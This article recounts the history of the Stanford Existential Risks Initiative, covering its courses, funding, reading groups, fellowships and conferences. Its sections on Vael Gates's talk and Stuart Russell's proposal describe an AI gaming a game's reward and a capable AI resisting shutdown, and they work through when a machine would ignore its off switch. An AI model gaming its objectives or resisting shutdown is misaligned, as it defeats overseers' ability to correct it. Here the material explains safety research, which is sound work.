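# Talks, Conferences and Discussion Events of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative

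## How the initiative began, its courses and its funding

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) is a programme of Stanford University faculty and students who work on dangers that could end human civilisation or the human species. Its main subjects are nuclear war, pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. Two Stanford scholars, Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards, direct it. Luby is an epidemiologist and professor of medicine who specialises in infectious disease and has worked at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Edwards has worked on climate change for about thirty years and before that mainly studied the role of computers in nuclear war. SERI is part of the Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), a research centre in Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies.

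An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A global catastrophic risk is, more broadly, a risk of harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity could recover. A war that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild. SERI did not keep the two terms apart at its launch. *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020), in the student newspaper The Stanford Daily, described SERI's goal as preventing global catastrophic risks, but defined these as threats to destroy civilisation or drive humans extinct, which is much closer to the meaning of existential risk.

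The four subjects were already standard in the field. Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), a report on diplomacy and governance, lists the same four first among its leading existential risks, followed by global totalitarianism, natural processes and "unknown unknowns". Descriptions of SERI's scope vary a little. The Luby Lab's page *Existential Risks* adds bioterrorism and environmental degradation and does not name AI, although several papers listed there are about language models.

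### Who founded it, and when

SERI opened to the public on Friday 15 May 2020. The Stanford Daily reported the launch five days later. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, also gives 2020 as the founding year in its recommendation, *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. The EA Forum wiki entry *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* gives the exact day but takes it from the newspaper, so it doesn't independently confirm the date.

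SERI's starting date is 15 May 2020, but 2019 sometimes appears as the starting year because of two earlier events. The course from which SERI grew, "Preventing Human Extinction", first ran in spring 2019. In December 2019, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy made its first grant for the work, to Stanford University. Its description of the grant, *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*, does not mention SERI. But the grant paid for student research and a speaker series, which were among the things SERI announced in May 2020, and Open Philanthropy later treated its support for SERI as a continuation of that grant.

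Accounts differ on who founded SERI. The Stanford Daily described an alliance of CISAC, Stanford Global Health, the local effective altruism community and the university's Science, Technology and Society programme (STS), which Edwards then directed. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and to act on it. Its student group at the university, Stanford EA, claims more of the credit. The group's *Meet the Team* lists the founders as Kuhan Jeyapragasan, its president at the time of the launch, and other members. In 2020, Luby recalled that "someone at Effective Altruism, maybe Kuhan" had got in touch, and that Open Philanthropy had approached him. The newspaper later amended its article to clarify that Jeyapragasan had designed SERI with others and had not brought the professors and the funder together.

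These versions are compatible if the students provided much of the initial push and the faculty a popular course and a home in the university. By June 2020 SERI had around 20 undergraduates, some of them alumni of the course and some members of Stanford EA, according to The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (2020).

### "Preventing Human Extinction"

Luby had the idea for the course. He grew up in Omaha, Nebraska, which had an air command base that he described to The Stanford Daily as an easy target for Soviet missiles, and living there started him thinking about extinction. In the summer of 2017 he wrote to Edwards, whom he had never met, to ask whether he would like to teach a course on preventing human extinction. Edwards, who had just accepted a job at Stanford but was still living in Ann Arbor, agreed within half an hour. Anchorage Daily News' *How elite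 schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023) dates Edwards's involvement to 2018, which probably refers to the year the two men developed the class.

They first taught it in spring 2019 under the code THINK 65, as part of Thinking Matters, Stanford's curriculum for first-year students. They had planned for 40 students and almost 100 came, according to Stanford News' *Stanford course on human extinction and cognitive biases strikes a chord* (2020). Enrolment was about 100 again the following year, when all teaching moved online because of the pandemic.

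The syllabus for that second year, *Preventing Human Extinction* (Edwards and Luby, 2020), scheduled 19 lectures over ten weeks, of which only eight covered the four threats, two on each. Luby covered pandemics, with one lecture on natural disease and one on synthetic biology, for which students read about Canadian researchers who had rebuilt an extinct poxvirus from mail-order DNA for $100,000. He also covered AI, starting with present-day narrow systems and ending with what people might do about a superintelligent one. Edwards covered nuclear war and environmental destruction, with one lecture on each danger and another on treaties, laws and other remedies.

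Most of the other eleven lectures were about why people think badly about such threats and what would help. Several dealt with cognitive biases such as availability bias, the tendency to give more weight to whatever comes easily to mind. Hardly anyone can picture a nuclear winter or a world eight degrees warmer. Luby's remedy was fiction, and students read David Mitchell's short story "The Siphoners" because stories are easier to recall than peer-reviewed papers. Another recurring idea was "silver buckshot", the directors' term for many partial measures taken together instead of a single silver bullet. One lecture in the eighth week was about whether it matters if humans go extinct sooner rather than later, a question that most of the course treated as settled.

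Lecture attendance counted for 10 per cent of the grade and discussion sections for 30 per cent. The other 60 per cent came from a term-long project in which students wrote an annotated bibliography, then an essay on one pathway to catastrophe and the obstacles to preventing it, and then a final paper. In 2020, one student wrote about nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and another wrote about a misaligned AI system, one whose goals conflict with those of its makers.

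The 2020 class met during the first months of COVID-19, but Luby and Edwards did not consider the disease a global catastrophic risk. Luby set a very high threshold, and COVID-19 was nowhere near it. Short of extinction, the worst cases in the course were ones in which humanity would lose its science and art and become largely illiterate, "things with no hope of recovery". Luby and Edwards told Stanford News that an existential threat was more likely to come from a synthetic or engineered disease. Their judgement is sound for existential risk, but it relies on the blurred terms described above. Under the broader definition, which does not require that recovery be impossible, a pandemic that disrupted the whole world at least arguably qualifies as a global catastrophic risk.

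They drew lessons from COVID-19 instead. Edwards told The Stanford Daily that the enormous changes in individual behaviour that spring had cut global carbon dioxide emissions by only 5 to 8 per cent. He took this as evidence that climate policy has to change infrastructure and cannot rely on voluntary restraint. Luby, who had always used the 1918 influenza as his example of a pandemic, expected to use COVID-19 from then on.

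Luby has also argued that universities are the right place for this work. According to Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *What's likely to cause human extinction and how can we avoid it*, he reasons that governments are short-sighted, non-governmental organisations lack resources and companies have no incentive to protect humanity, while universities have many kinds of expertise and plenty of young people with new ideas. Academia is less free than this argument implies. Founders Pledge quotes the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves as saying that academic disciplines tend to regard very applied work as intellectually undemanding, so doctoral students who care about existential risk often put it off until later in their careers.

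### The courses today, and what outsiders can use

Luby and Edwards still teach the course in the spring quarter, now as COLLEGE 107. As of April 2026, its description in the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Courses* is close to the 2020 text, but it adds political and economic barriers to the psychological, social and epistemological ones and no longer lists role-playing as a method.

SERI's faculty and postdoctoral researchers teach three more courses, all on AI. Max Lamparth offers introductions to AI safety (STS 10) and AI governance (CS 134, also listed as STS 14), and Anna Ferl teaches "Technology, Agency, and Power" (STS 148), which treats AI as a social as well as a technical system. SERI also recommends courses by other Stanford staff on biosecurity and nuclear strategy, and one on AI law and policy. None of these courses is devoted to climate change. The general course keeps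 the original balance of four threats, but the newer teaching has moved heavily towards AI. SERI's website lists past courses on a separate page.

Readers outside Stanford cannot enrol, but the 2020 syllabus, hosted by Open Philanthropy, works fairly well as a reading list. Many of the items are free online, including the Future of Life Institute's timeline of nuclear close calls, a summary for teachers of the UN climate panel's report on 1.5°C of warming, and Project Drawdown's ranking of climate solutions. Others are only available through Canvas, Stanford's internal course system, but the syllabus gives their authors and titles, so readers can usually find them through a library. The AI governance course has its own public website. Readers who prefer to study in a group could look at *Introducing the Existential Risks Introductory Course (ERIC)*, which describes an eight-week programme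 of readings and 90-minute discussions. The programme is not connected with SERI's teaching but covers many of the same topics.

### The grants

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was SERI's main early funder. Its first grant, $250,000 in December 2019, let Luby and Edwards expand their work beyond the classroom. Its second provided $1.5 million over two years for what Open Philanthropy listed as student fellowships, research, career development, a speaker series and faculty support. Good Ventures, the foundation that finances many of Open Philanthropy's grants, dates this award to January 2021 in its *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*. Talks were among the stated uses of both grants, but neither funder divided the sums by purpose, so the cost of the talks is unknown. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative General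 Support* records a later gift of $630,000 for no specified use.

Some of the money went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that handles purchases, contracts and stipends for university groups. In EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), a report from the Long-Term Future Fund, Ozzie Gooen explained that prestigious universities often have very restrictive spending rules, and that BERI can pay for things the universities will not. The Fund makes grants on the basis of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Its $60,000 for SERI went towards stipends, seed grants for graduate students, a spring conference and future courses.

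Two private donors, Jaan Tallinn and Jed McCaleb, also contributed, through a process in which a panel of recommenders assesses applications and the donors decide how much to trust each recommender. The amounts appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) and *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), both of which warn that some listed grants might never go through. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowship* dates the first grant for summer stipends to May 2021, but Open Philanthropy later referred to it as March 2021 support.

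| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $250,000 | Student research and a speaker series |
| Second half of 2020 | Tallinn and McCaleb, via Survival and Flourishing Fund | $69,000 and $56,000 | General support |
| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $1,500,000 over two years | Fellowships, research, careers, a speaker series, faculty support |
| March or May 2021 | Open Philanthropy, to BERI | $210,000 | Stipends for the summer fellowship |
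| April 2021 | EA Funds, through BERI | $60,000 | Stipends, seed grants, a conference, future courses |
| First half of 2021 | Tallinn and McCaleb, via Survival and Flourishing Fund | $333,000 and $14,000 | BERI's collaboration with SERI |
| Undated | Open Philanthropy | Up to $24,000 | Copies of Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* for conference attendees |
| Undated, after March 2021 | Open Philanthropy, to BERI | $400,000 | Summer fellowship |
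| Undated, after January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $630,000 | General support |

These grants total about $3.5 million if every funder paid in full, with roughly 85 per cent coming from Open Philanthropy. The EA Forum entry gives a lower total, partly because it stops in June 2022 and partly because it leaves out the $347,000 that Tallinn and McCaleb assigned to the collaboration with BERI.

SERI's dependence on one funder worried people at the time, including the funder itself. Gooen wrote that Open Philanthropy and BERI both wanted SERI to have a wider set of backers, and he wondered whether his own fund would add diversity if it deferred to Open Philanthropy's judgement. He approved the grant after hearing glowing reviews from people close to the Stanford EA community, who were not neutral. Founders Pledge recommended SERI partly on the strength of Open Philanthropy's research and disclosed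 that it had also received grants from Open Philanthropy. These endorsements are therefore not fully independent of one another. Founders Pledge acknowledged that SERI had no long track record and that any effect on students' careers would be slow and hard to measure. It also identified two gaps that new donors could fill for about $100,000 a year each: a postdoctoral researcher who would also teach, and part of the salary of Edwards, who has no tenured post at Stanford and depends on grants and gifts.

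### What the launch plan promised

In May 2020 SERI announced paid summer projects, a link to a degree and a speaker series. The summer projects were the furthest along. Between 10 and 20 undergraduates would each receive $7,500 in Open Philanthropy funding to do research under a mentor. The first grant could cover the total of $75,000 to $150,000, with some money left for speakers.

SERI hoped to fit its activities during the academic year into "Catastrophic Risks and Solutions", a new concentration in the STS major that also grew out of the course. The concentration deliberately covered more than extinction risks. Edwards told The Stanford Daily that students could use it to study a large earthquake in the Bay Area or a campaign of genocide.

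The speaker series was the least specific of SERI's promises. SERI expected to invite mentors from the summer programme and Stanford professors who worked on issues such as climate change. Students who did not get summer funding could take part through the talks. The Stanford Daily first reported plans to host Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, then printed a correction saying the plans were not yet definite.

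## Speaker talks, reading groups and their effect on students

SERI held talks after its launch. Its EA Forum entry, last edited in July 2022, lists "various speaker events and discussions" among the initiative's activities. SERI's website has pages for the 2020 and 2021 student projects, past courses and the proceedings of later conferences, but its menu has none for the talks. No dated announcement or recording of a talk in the series has been found, so the speakers and their arguments remain unknown. It is also unconfirmed whether Toby Ord ever spoke in the series.

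SERI's advertising may partly explain why outsiders can find so little about its talks. The Stanford Daily reported in 2020 that SERI would publicise its speaker events through Stanford mailing lists and interest groups, which leave few public records. Some recordings may still exist. A reader commenting on *CERI Research Symposium Presentations* (2022), a list of talks from a similar programme in Cambridge, suggested adding those talks to the podcast EA Radio, alongside SERI's. The reader may have meant SERI's conference talks rather than its speaker events, but the podcast is the best lead for finding recordings.

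### Talks that other groups hosted

Stanford EA ran several talks that could be mistaken for SERI's. It used flyers and cardboard signs at a student societies fair to advertise a large talk by William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, the group's president, recalled this in a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. The talk seems to date from autumn 2019, before SERI existed. Stanford EA also ran a series on US policy, and during the pandemic it invited speakers from Britain, Australia and Sweden to talk by video.

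The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) hosted Vael Gates's 2022 talk on AI risk as one of its weekly seminars. It is the talk most easily mistaken for a SERI event, because Gates was a postdoctoral researcher at both HAI and CISAC, where SERI is based. This section includes it because it is free to watch and covers an argument that SERI's students often discussed.

Gates (2022) spent the first 23 minutes on the case that advanced AI could kill everyone. Gates argued that AI systems were moving from single tasks, such as translation, towards many tasks at once, and that more data and computing power kept improving them. In a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, the median estimate was an even chance that within about 45 years machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median researcher also gave a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad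 outcome, such as human extinction.

Gates then turned to the alignment problem, the difficulty of building systems that do what people want. Designers had trained an AI to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, and it circled one corner of the course collecting bonuses and never finished the race. With a more capable system, the same kind of mistake could be much harder to fix. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running and gains resources, so a system that plans ahead might resist being switched off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." If a system did resist, people might get only one attempt at building it correctly.

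The argument depends most on this last step, because imperfect alignment would be a more ordinary problem if engineers could always switch off a faulty system and try again. Gates said that systems might have the incentive to resist if they act enough like agents, and he invited the audience to judge the reasoning.

The rest of the talk was about more than 70 interviews with AI researchers. About 76 per cent of them had heard of AI safety, but only 39 per cent had heard of AI alignment. The full recording is on HAI's website and YouTube, and Gates's written version includes slides and a transcript. Gates lets anyone reuse the first 23 minutes without credit, so they are a convenient script for a student group, although their examples of AI systems date from spring 2022. Gates uploaded a newer talk in March 2023.

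### How the reading groups ran

Founders Pledge credits SERI with four discussion groups, which covered Ord's book *The Precipice*, AI safety, biosecurity, and existential risks and the social sciences. Jeyapragasan attributes them to Stanford EA, the first three in *Stanford EA has Grown During the Pandemic; Your Group Can Too* (late 2020) and the social science group in *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI* (2021). Both can be right, since many of the same students ran SERI and Stanford EA, but the evidence on how well the groups worked comes from Stanford EA.

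The *Precipice* group, which began in spring 2020, is the best documented. Members met on Zoom and used a shared document of discussion questions and searchable copies of the book. The organisers admitted people from outside Stanford, who made up more than half of the participants. Attendance fell over the weeks, and Jeyapragasan thought that a group of only Stanford students would have become too small to continue. In a later worldwide version, cohorts of four to eight people, including a facilitator, read the book over eight weeks. Each week involved about an hour and a half of reading and about the same amount of discussion.

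Graduates of Stanford EA's introductory course started the AI safety group and published its readings and discussion sheets. The biosecurity group grew out of an online social between the Stanford and Cambridge effective altruism groups and had members from several universities. A Stanford EA board member ran the social science group and wrote a syllabus for it, but Jeyapragasan doesn't describe its sessions or attendance.

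### Do recurring programmes keep students?

Jeyapragasan's main lesson from these years was that recurring programmes keep students involved much better than one-off events. He preferred programmes where students were expected to attend and do some preparation, ideally every week, to talks, socials and workshops without follow-up.

He based this on comparing the group's old events with a new course, and large sections of that course with small ones. For a few years Stanford EA held weekly discussions and an occasional talk, and gained no new committed members. It then started an introductory fellowship, a course of weekly readings and discussion. The first version put 15 to 20 students in one section. Only one of them became more involved, despite free catered food every week, and Jeyapragasan attributed that mostly to the student's friendship with an organiser. He then split later fellows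 into groups of two to five per organiser, and found that groups of three worked best. After that, five to ten Stanford fellows regularly asked to do more, and one to three became highly engaged organisers each quarter.

These results are clearer evidence for small groups than for recurring events. The large section that produced one recruit met weekly and counted as recurring under Jeyapragasan's definition. The old discussions were also weekly, but they did not count as recurring because people could drop in without preparing. The later fellowships differed from the first mainly in giving each student more attention. Organisers could answer individual students' objections and became friends with the people they taught.

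Jeyapragasan's own history supports this. He went to a few of the early discussions and found them stimulating but intimidating. They moved quickly and did not help him decide what to do with his life. They also took place on Sunday afternoons, when he often had homework due the next day. He stayed on the edge of the group for about three years. A one-off retreat for group organisers in 2019 brought him back, though he attended only because another member couldn't go. There he learned about grants for organising student groups and applied for one.

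That grant is one of the biggest problems with the comparison. It began in September 2019 and paid him for 20 hours a week, but he estimated that he spent about 40 on effective altruism. He also advertised much more heavily than his predecessors. Then the pandemic moved everything online, and new students had few other ways to meet people. By late 2020 the group had about twice as many active organisers and twice as much weekly programming as before the pandemic. Any of these changes could have raised the number of committed members, even if the format had stayed the same.

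Students who sign up for weeks of reading are also probably keener than those who come to hear a speaker, so more of them would stay in any case. Jeyapragasan counted the people who stayed but did not say how many Stanford students began each quarter, so the proportion who stayed is unknown. Nobody seems to have tried the fairer test of assigning everyone who applied in one quarter at random to large or small sections and checking a year later who was still involved.

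The small groups also have drawbacks. At three fellows per organiser, 18 students need six organisers instead of one. A reader of *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI* worried that one dropout would demoralise such a small group. When Stanford EA opened its course to people worldwide, it had 300 participants in one term and struggled to find enough facilitators. Jeyapragasan later thought he had tried too hard to make the group a "factory of impact", with so much outreach that the most committed members got too little help.

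Some one-off events had lasting results. The social with Cambridge led to the biosecurity group. A talk by Amy Huang of the Good Food Institute, a charity that promotes alternatives to animal products, inspired graduates of the introductory fellowship to found a Stanford chapter of the Alternative Protein Project. The chapter later ran a class for nearly 100 people. An average of about 50 students attended Stanford EA's first two introductory presentations, and many signed up for the fellowship.

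In these cases the people who came had something to join afterwards, or were already involved. Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied to Jeyapragasan that in his experience talks had found many good people, but a group lost most of the benefit if it neglected the advertising, organisation or follow-up. Jeyapragasan largely agreed, and called his introductory presentation one of the most valuable things he had done that year. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Jeyapragasan, suggested that student groups invite more guest speakers because specialists can answer objections that students cannot.

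It makes sense for student organisers to use talks to meet new people and small groups to keep them involved. The evidence is one group's experience, but the approach takes little effort to try.

### Summer fellowships

The summer fellowship was the most demanding activity that SERI offered students. In 2020, scores of applicants found a mentor and wrote a project proposal, as the application required, and climate change was the most popular subject. The 2021 programme had about 70 places and lasted ten weeks, and SERI ran it with researchers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Jeyapragasan estimated that SERI was running a large majority of the world's internships on existential risk and longtermism that year, partly because the Oxford institute could not run its own.

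Past fellowship projects included a study of the nuclear hotline and forecasts of how quickly AI might overtake people. Work listed under SERI on the EA Forum in the second half of 2021 includes a four-part study of computing power and AI, an article on what economists could do about pandemics, and another on nuclear espionage and AI governance. The fellowship was also open to students at other universities, so its results do not measure outcomes for Stanford students specifically.

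In 2022, SERI and two similar programmes, in Cambridge and Switzerland, jointly surveyed their fellows. All three paid fellows to do research with a mentor.

| 2022 programme | Applications | Fellows | Length | Stipend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford (SERI) | About 325 | 33 | 10 weeks | $7,500 |
| Cambridge (CERI) | About 650 | 24 | 10 weeks | About $7,060 |
| Switzerland (CHERI) | About 80 | 21 | 8 weeks | About $6,000 |

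Fellows answered anonymous questionnaires at the start, middle and end of the summer. Of the 78 fellows, 68 answered at least one and 50 answered the last. Only 20 completed all three, and the organisers could match only 25 of the final responses to responses from the start, so the figures on how fellows' views changed over the summer are less reliable than those on what they thought at the end.

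At the start, fellows put their chance of spending at least five years in work closely related to existential risk at about 80 per cent on average, and this did not measurably rise. Their confidence about taking on a large research project hardly changed either, although a few became much less confident. However, they rated their gain in research skill at 5.7 out of 10 on average, where 5 meant the gain from an ordinary academic internship. They named networking, learning to do research and becoming stronger candidates for academic jobs as the most valuable parts of the fellowship.

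The programmes mostly helped people who were already convinced that work on existential risk was important. SERI advertised that year through the EA Forum, effective altruism conferences and personal contacts, which would tend to attract such people. A summer programme at the University of Chicago recruited only that university's students, about two-thirds of whom were new to the subject. One of its organisers reported a dramatic rise in how important participants thought work on existential risk was. That programme used a different questionnaire, but the contrast suggests that a fellowship can change minds if it admits people who are not yet convinced.

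Meeting in person helped fellows make more contacts. Fully remote fellows felt able to ask about four others for a career favour and expected to stay in touch with two, compared with about ten and five for those who spent at least some time together. Of SERI's 33 fellows, 21 were remote. Women made up 14 to 30 per cent of respondents, depending on the programme, and SERI appeared to have the lowest share.

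### SERI MATS and similar programmes

Victor Warlop and Oliver Zhang, who had worked on SERI's hackathons and summer programmes, went on to run SERI MATS (ML Alignment Theory Scholars), a training programme for new AI safety researchers. Participants attended seminars and did research under experienced mentors, who later included Neel Nanda of DeepMind and Ethan Perez of Anthropic. SERI MATS advertised a programme in April 2022, a winter cohort that October and a summer cohort in April 2023. It later separated from SERI and continued as MATS, an independent programme based in Berkeley.

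Many MATS alumni have published at leading conferences or joined AI safety teams. It is hard to say how much of this MATS caused, since the programme is selective and its participants might have succeeded anyway. Still, MATS is probably the most visible result of SERI's work with students, though it covers only one of SERI's four subjects.

Jeyapragasan also credited SERI with inspiring the Cambridge initiative and another then planned for Harvard and MIT. The Cambridge initiative kept a better public record. It ended its 2022 fellowship with a research symposium and put most of the talks on YouTube, leaving some out because they contained hazardous information or for other reasons.

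### Did donors steer students towards AI?

In a July 2023 article on AI safety at elite universities, The Washington Post reported that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on bringing talented people into the field. A new fellowship offered undergraduate leaders as much as $80,000 a year. It also provided $14,500 towards their health insurance, and their groups could claim expenses of up to $100,000. SERI, which Open Philanthropy also funded, sponsored one of the student clubs.

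Critics told the newspaper that the movement was unscientific and fixated on one kind of catastrophe. Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's work on ethical AI, said "The conversation is just hijacked." Gebru and others argued that the movement drew attention away from harms already happening, such as racist algorithms in mortgage lending. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that such harms deserved a serious response but had the same cause as the larger risks: AI systems that don't behave as their programmers intended. Open Philanthropy had chosen the larger risks partly because others neglected them as speculative. He added that people had also regarded pandemics as theoretical before COVID-19.

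SERI's two directors disagreed. Edwards had expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but found that some cared more about an AI that might destroy humanity. He objected to the field's practice of checking ideas through comments on online forums, which authors used to revise their work. He compared this to peer review without the experts, "a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out." He did not believe AI could take over the computers needed to end humanity, because too many people would stay involved for another 20 or 30 years. He still thought climate change was the bigger threat, although ChatGPT had led him to make room for AI safety.

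Luby found the arguments about AI more convincing and had reordered his lessons to show students the imminent risks. He said nobody needed to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to be worried.

The report centred on Gabriel Mukobi, a student who helped start the club Stanford AI Alignment in 2022. Mukobi had cared most about animal welfare and at first found it hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity. He changed his mind after joining Stanford EA and watching AI improve. He planned for the club to recruit widely and guide the most promising students into the field, while avoiding "targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" to protect its reputation. An email inviting students to a seminar for course credit offered free bubble tea and did not mention effective altruism or longtermism. When the newspaper told him that some people considered the movement cultish, he said he understood the concern.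 About 100 students had completed the club's discussion programmes by the time of the report.

The effect of donors' money on students' priorities is hard to separate from the effect of AI's own progress. Applicants in 2020 mostly wanted to work on climate change, whereas the fellows of 2022 most often ranked AI as the greatest risk, and climate change fell further in their rankings over the summer. But AI advanced quickly in those two years, and SERI was by then recruiting from a different group of people. Donors most plausibly influenced students by paying for clubs, fellowships and jobs for those interested in AI, while students worried about nuclear war had far fewer such opportunities.

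The complaint about persuasion is stronger, and Jeyapragasan accepted some of it in his interview a year earlier. Wiblin asked him about a critic who thought that groups that counted their highly engaged members slipped into trying to convert people. Jeyapragasan had recommended such a count in 2021, but in the interview he said that organisers should admit what they didn't know and help members reason carefully, and that a sales pitch would put off the thoughtful people they most wanted. Edwards looked to the university for a remedy. He told the newspaper that a postdoctoral fellow would soon teach alignment in the computer science department as "a regular Stanford class," without students or outside experts in charge.

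### Student groups in 2025 and 2026

Student clubs were still part of SERI's events in 2026. The agenda for that year's symposium, on SERI's website, set aside time at lunch for "Club Tabling", where student groups could recruit, and for a poster session. It did not name the clubs. Stanford AI Alignment and Stanford EA are the obvious candidates, but neither has a confirmed programme of events for 2025 or 2026. The reading groups listed under SERI's name date from 2020 and 2021, so a student who wants to join a group would need to check with the clubs directly.

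## The virtual conferences of 2021 and 2022

The largest events that SERI's student organisers ran were two online conferences, on 17 and 18 April 2021 and on 26 and 27 February 2022. They were the first two in an annual series, since SERI's *Stanford Existential Risks Conference, April 20-22, 2023* describes that year's meeting as the third. Both were free, and anyone could apply. No recording or full programme of either has been found, so "advertised" below means that SERI announced a speaker but nothing from the event itself confirms the talk.

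### April 2021

The application took about five minutes, and SERI extended the deadline from 9 to 12 April. Everyone it accepted got a link to the event and could ask SERI to mail them a free copy of Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Some speakers gave talks, and others took questions in live sessions. Attendees could also arrange one-to-one meetings, which SERI hoped would connect mentors with students, employers with job-seekers, and funders with people who wanted grants.

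A week before the conference, Kuhan Jeyapragasan, posting as kuhanj (2021), asked EA Forum readers what to ask the speakers, in *What Questions Should We Ask Speakers at the Stanford Existential Risks Conference?* Two readers replied. One asked how far ordinary risk management applies to existential risks, and the other asked about obscure risks and which risk was the biggest. Most of the names in this table also come from the post.

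| Advertised speaker | Position at the time | Session |
|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | Oxford philosopher | Talk |
| Stuart Russell | AI researcher, author of *Human Compatible* | Talk |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | Talk |
| Ajeya Cotra | Senior research analyst, Open Philanthropy | Questions |
| Helen Toner | Director of strategy, Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | Questions |
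| Jaan Tallinn | Co-founder of Skype and of two organisations on existential risk | Questions |
| Rose Gottemoeller | Former deputy secretary general of NATO, lecturer at Stanford | Questions |
| Christoph Winter | Director, Legal Priorities Project; assistant professor in Mexico | Questions |
| Habiba Islam | Adviser, 80,000 Hours | Questions |
| Natalie Cargill | Chief executive, Longview Philanthropy | Questions |
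| Paul Brest | Former dean of Stanford Law School, former president of the Hewlett Foundation | Questions |
| Hilary Greaves | Oxford philosopher, director of the Global Priorities Institute | Panel |
| Shelly Kagan | Yale philosopher | Panel |
| Kevin Esvelt | Assistant professor, MIT Media Lab | Panel |
| Stephen Luby | Co-director of SERI | Panel |

Founders Pledge wrote afterwards that the event had brought together Russell, Gottemoeller and others. This is the closest thing to confirmation that anyone named in the table took part, though the charity may have relied on the advertised list. It also took the line-up as evidence that Stanford could attract important people to a new programme.

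More than 1,000 people from over 50 countries attended, according to the organisers' count in *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI*. The post doesn't specify whether this means people who registered or logged in, and the two numbers can differ widely for a free online event. Even half the figure would be about five times the enrolment of "Preventing Human Extinction".

The panel was about teaching longtermism, and each of its four members taught a related course. Greaves had taught population ethics, which asks how to compare futures in which different numbers of people exist. Kagan taught "Ethics and the Future". Esvelt's course was called "The Great Problems", and Luby's was "Preventing Human Extinction".

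What the four said to each other is unknown, but the courses suggest two ways to approach the subject. A philosopher can start by asking whether people who don't exist yet matter, and how much. Luby's course started with the dangers and gave that question a single lecture. His approach probably suits more students, because someone who rejects longtermism can still want to prevent a pandemic, but it also makes it easier to leave the case for longtermism unexamined.

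### February 2022

The second conference kept the format, covered SERI's usual four subjects, and put more emphasis on helping people enter the field. SERI promised to present career, internship, funding and research opportunities, and it offered selected attendees extra mentorship and introductions. It also wanted attendees to share an understanding of how large the risks were and what people could do about them.

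In one announcement, SERI welcomed students who were only planning to work on existential risk. The other, *Stanford Existential Risks Conference*, was aimed at faculty, graduate students and professionals, with some places for undergraduates and others who already knew the subject well. The conference would mostly have drawn people who were already interested, much as the summer fellowship did. No attendance figure for 2022 has been found.

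The advertised speakers included Russell, William MacAskill and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. SERI identified MacAskill and Russell by their books and described Bankman-Fried as an "existential risk philanthropist" and the world's richest person under 30. Nothing confirms that he spoke. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, according to 80,000 Hours (2022). *Sam Bankman-Fried on prospect of prison* (Beltran, 2022) reported that FTX had raided its customers' funds.

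All the staff of the Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grant-making venture, resigned, so people whom the conference had encouraged to look for funding lost one possible source. 80,000 Hours had recorded a long interview with him in the same month as the conference. The interview is probably the best guide to what he would have told SERI's audience. Its host, Rob Wiblin, later added a new introduction and published clarifications about diminishing returns and risk aversion, which affect how much risk a donor should take with money meant for good causes.

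The only 2022 talk documented by the speaker or their institution is by Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank. GCRI's *Speaking Engagements* and Baum's *Conferences & Events* both list a remote talk on 26 February, of which only the title survives, "Practical approaches to addressing global catastrophic risk".

### What the speakers were arguing at the time

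Anyone looking for recordings could start with the podcast EA Radio and archived copies of the conference's website, which listed the 2021 speakers. Several of the speakers also made their main arguments in public elsewhere at around the same time, and those versions could serve as a fallback. Their SERI sessions may have been different, but well-known speakers tend to repeat their arguments.

In 2021 Russell was giving a talk called "Human Compatible AI", which UCSB's *2021 Responsible Machine Learning Summit* summarizes. He expected AI eventually to make better decisions than humans in many real situations. Engineers normally give a system a fixed objective, but nobody can write down everything people care about, so the objective leaves something out and a very capable system would pursue it regardless. Russell proposed building machines that are unsure what people want and have to consult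 them. He also defended this proposal before three critics in *Stuart Russell Human Compatible AI Roundtable with Allan Dafoe, Rob Reich*.

A small calculation shows why uncertainty might help. Suppose a machine estimates that its plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to its owner. If it acts at once, the average result is +2. If it waits, and the owner knows which case is real and switches it off in the bad one, the average is +5. The machine does better by leaving the off switch alone, which is an answer to the worry about off switches in Vael Gates's talk.

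The answer doesn't hold if the machine becomes certain its plan is good, because it then gains nothing by waiting, even if the plan is bad. It may also not hold if owners often switch off good plans by mistake, since the machine may then do better to ignore them. Three days before his SERI talk, Baum gave a seminar at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI entitled "Nonhuman-compatible AI", which suggests he may also have objected that machines trained to serve human preferences could neglect other species.

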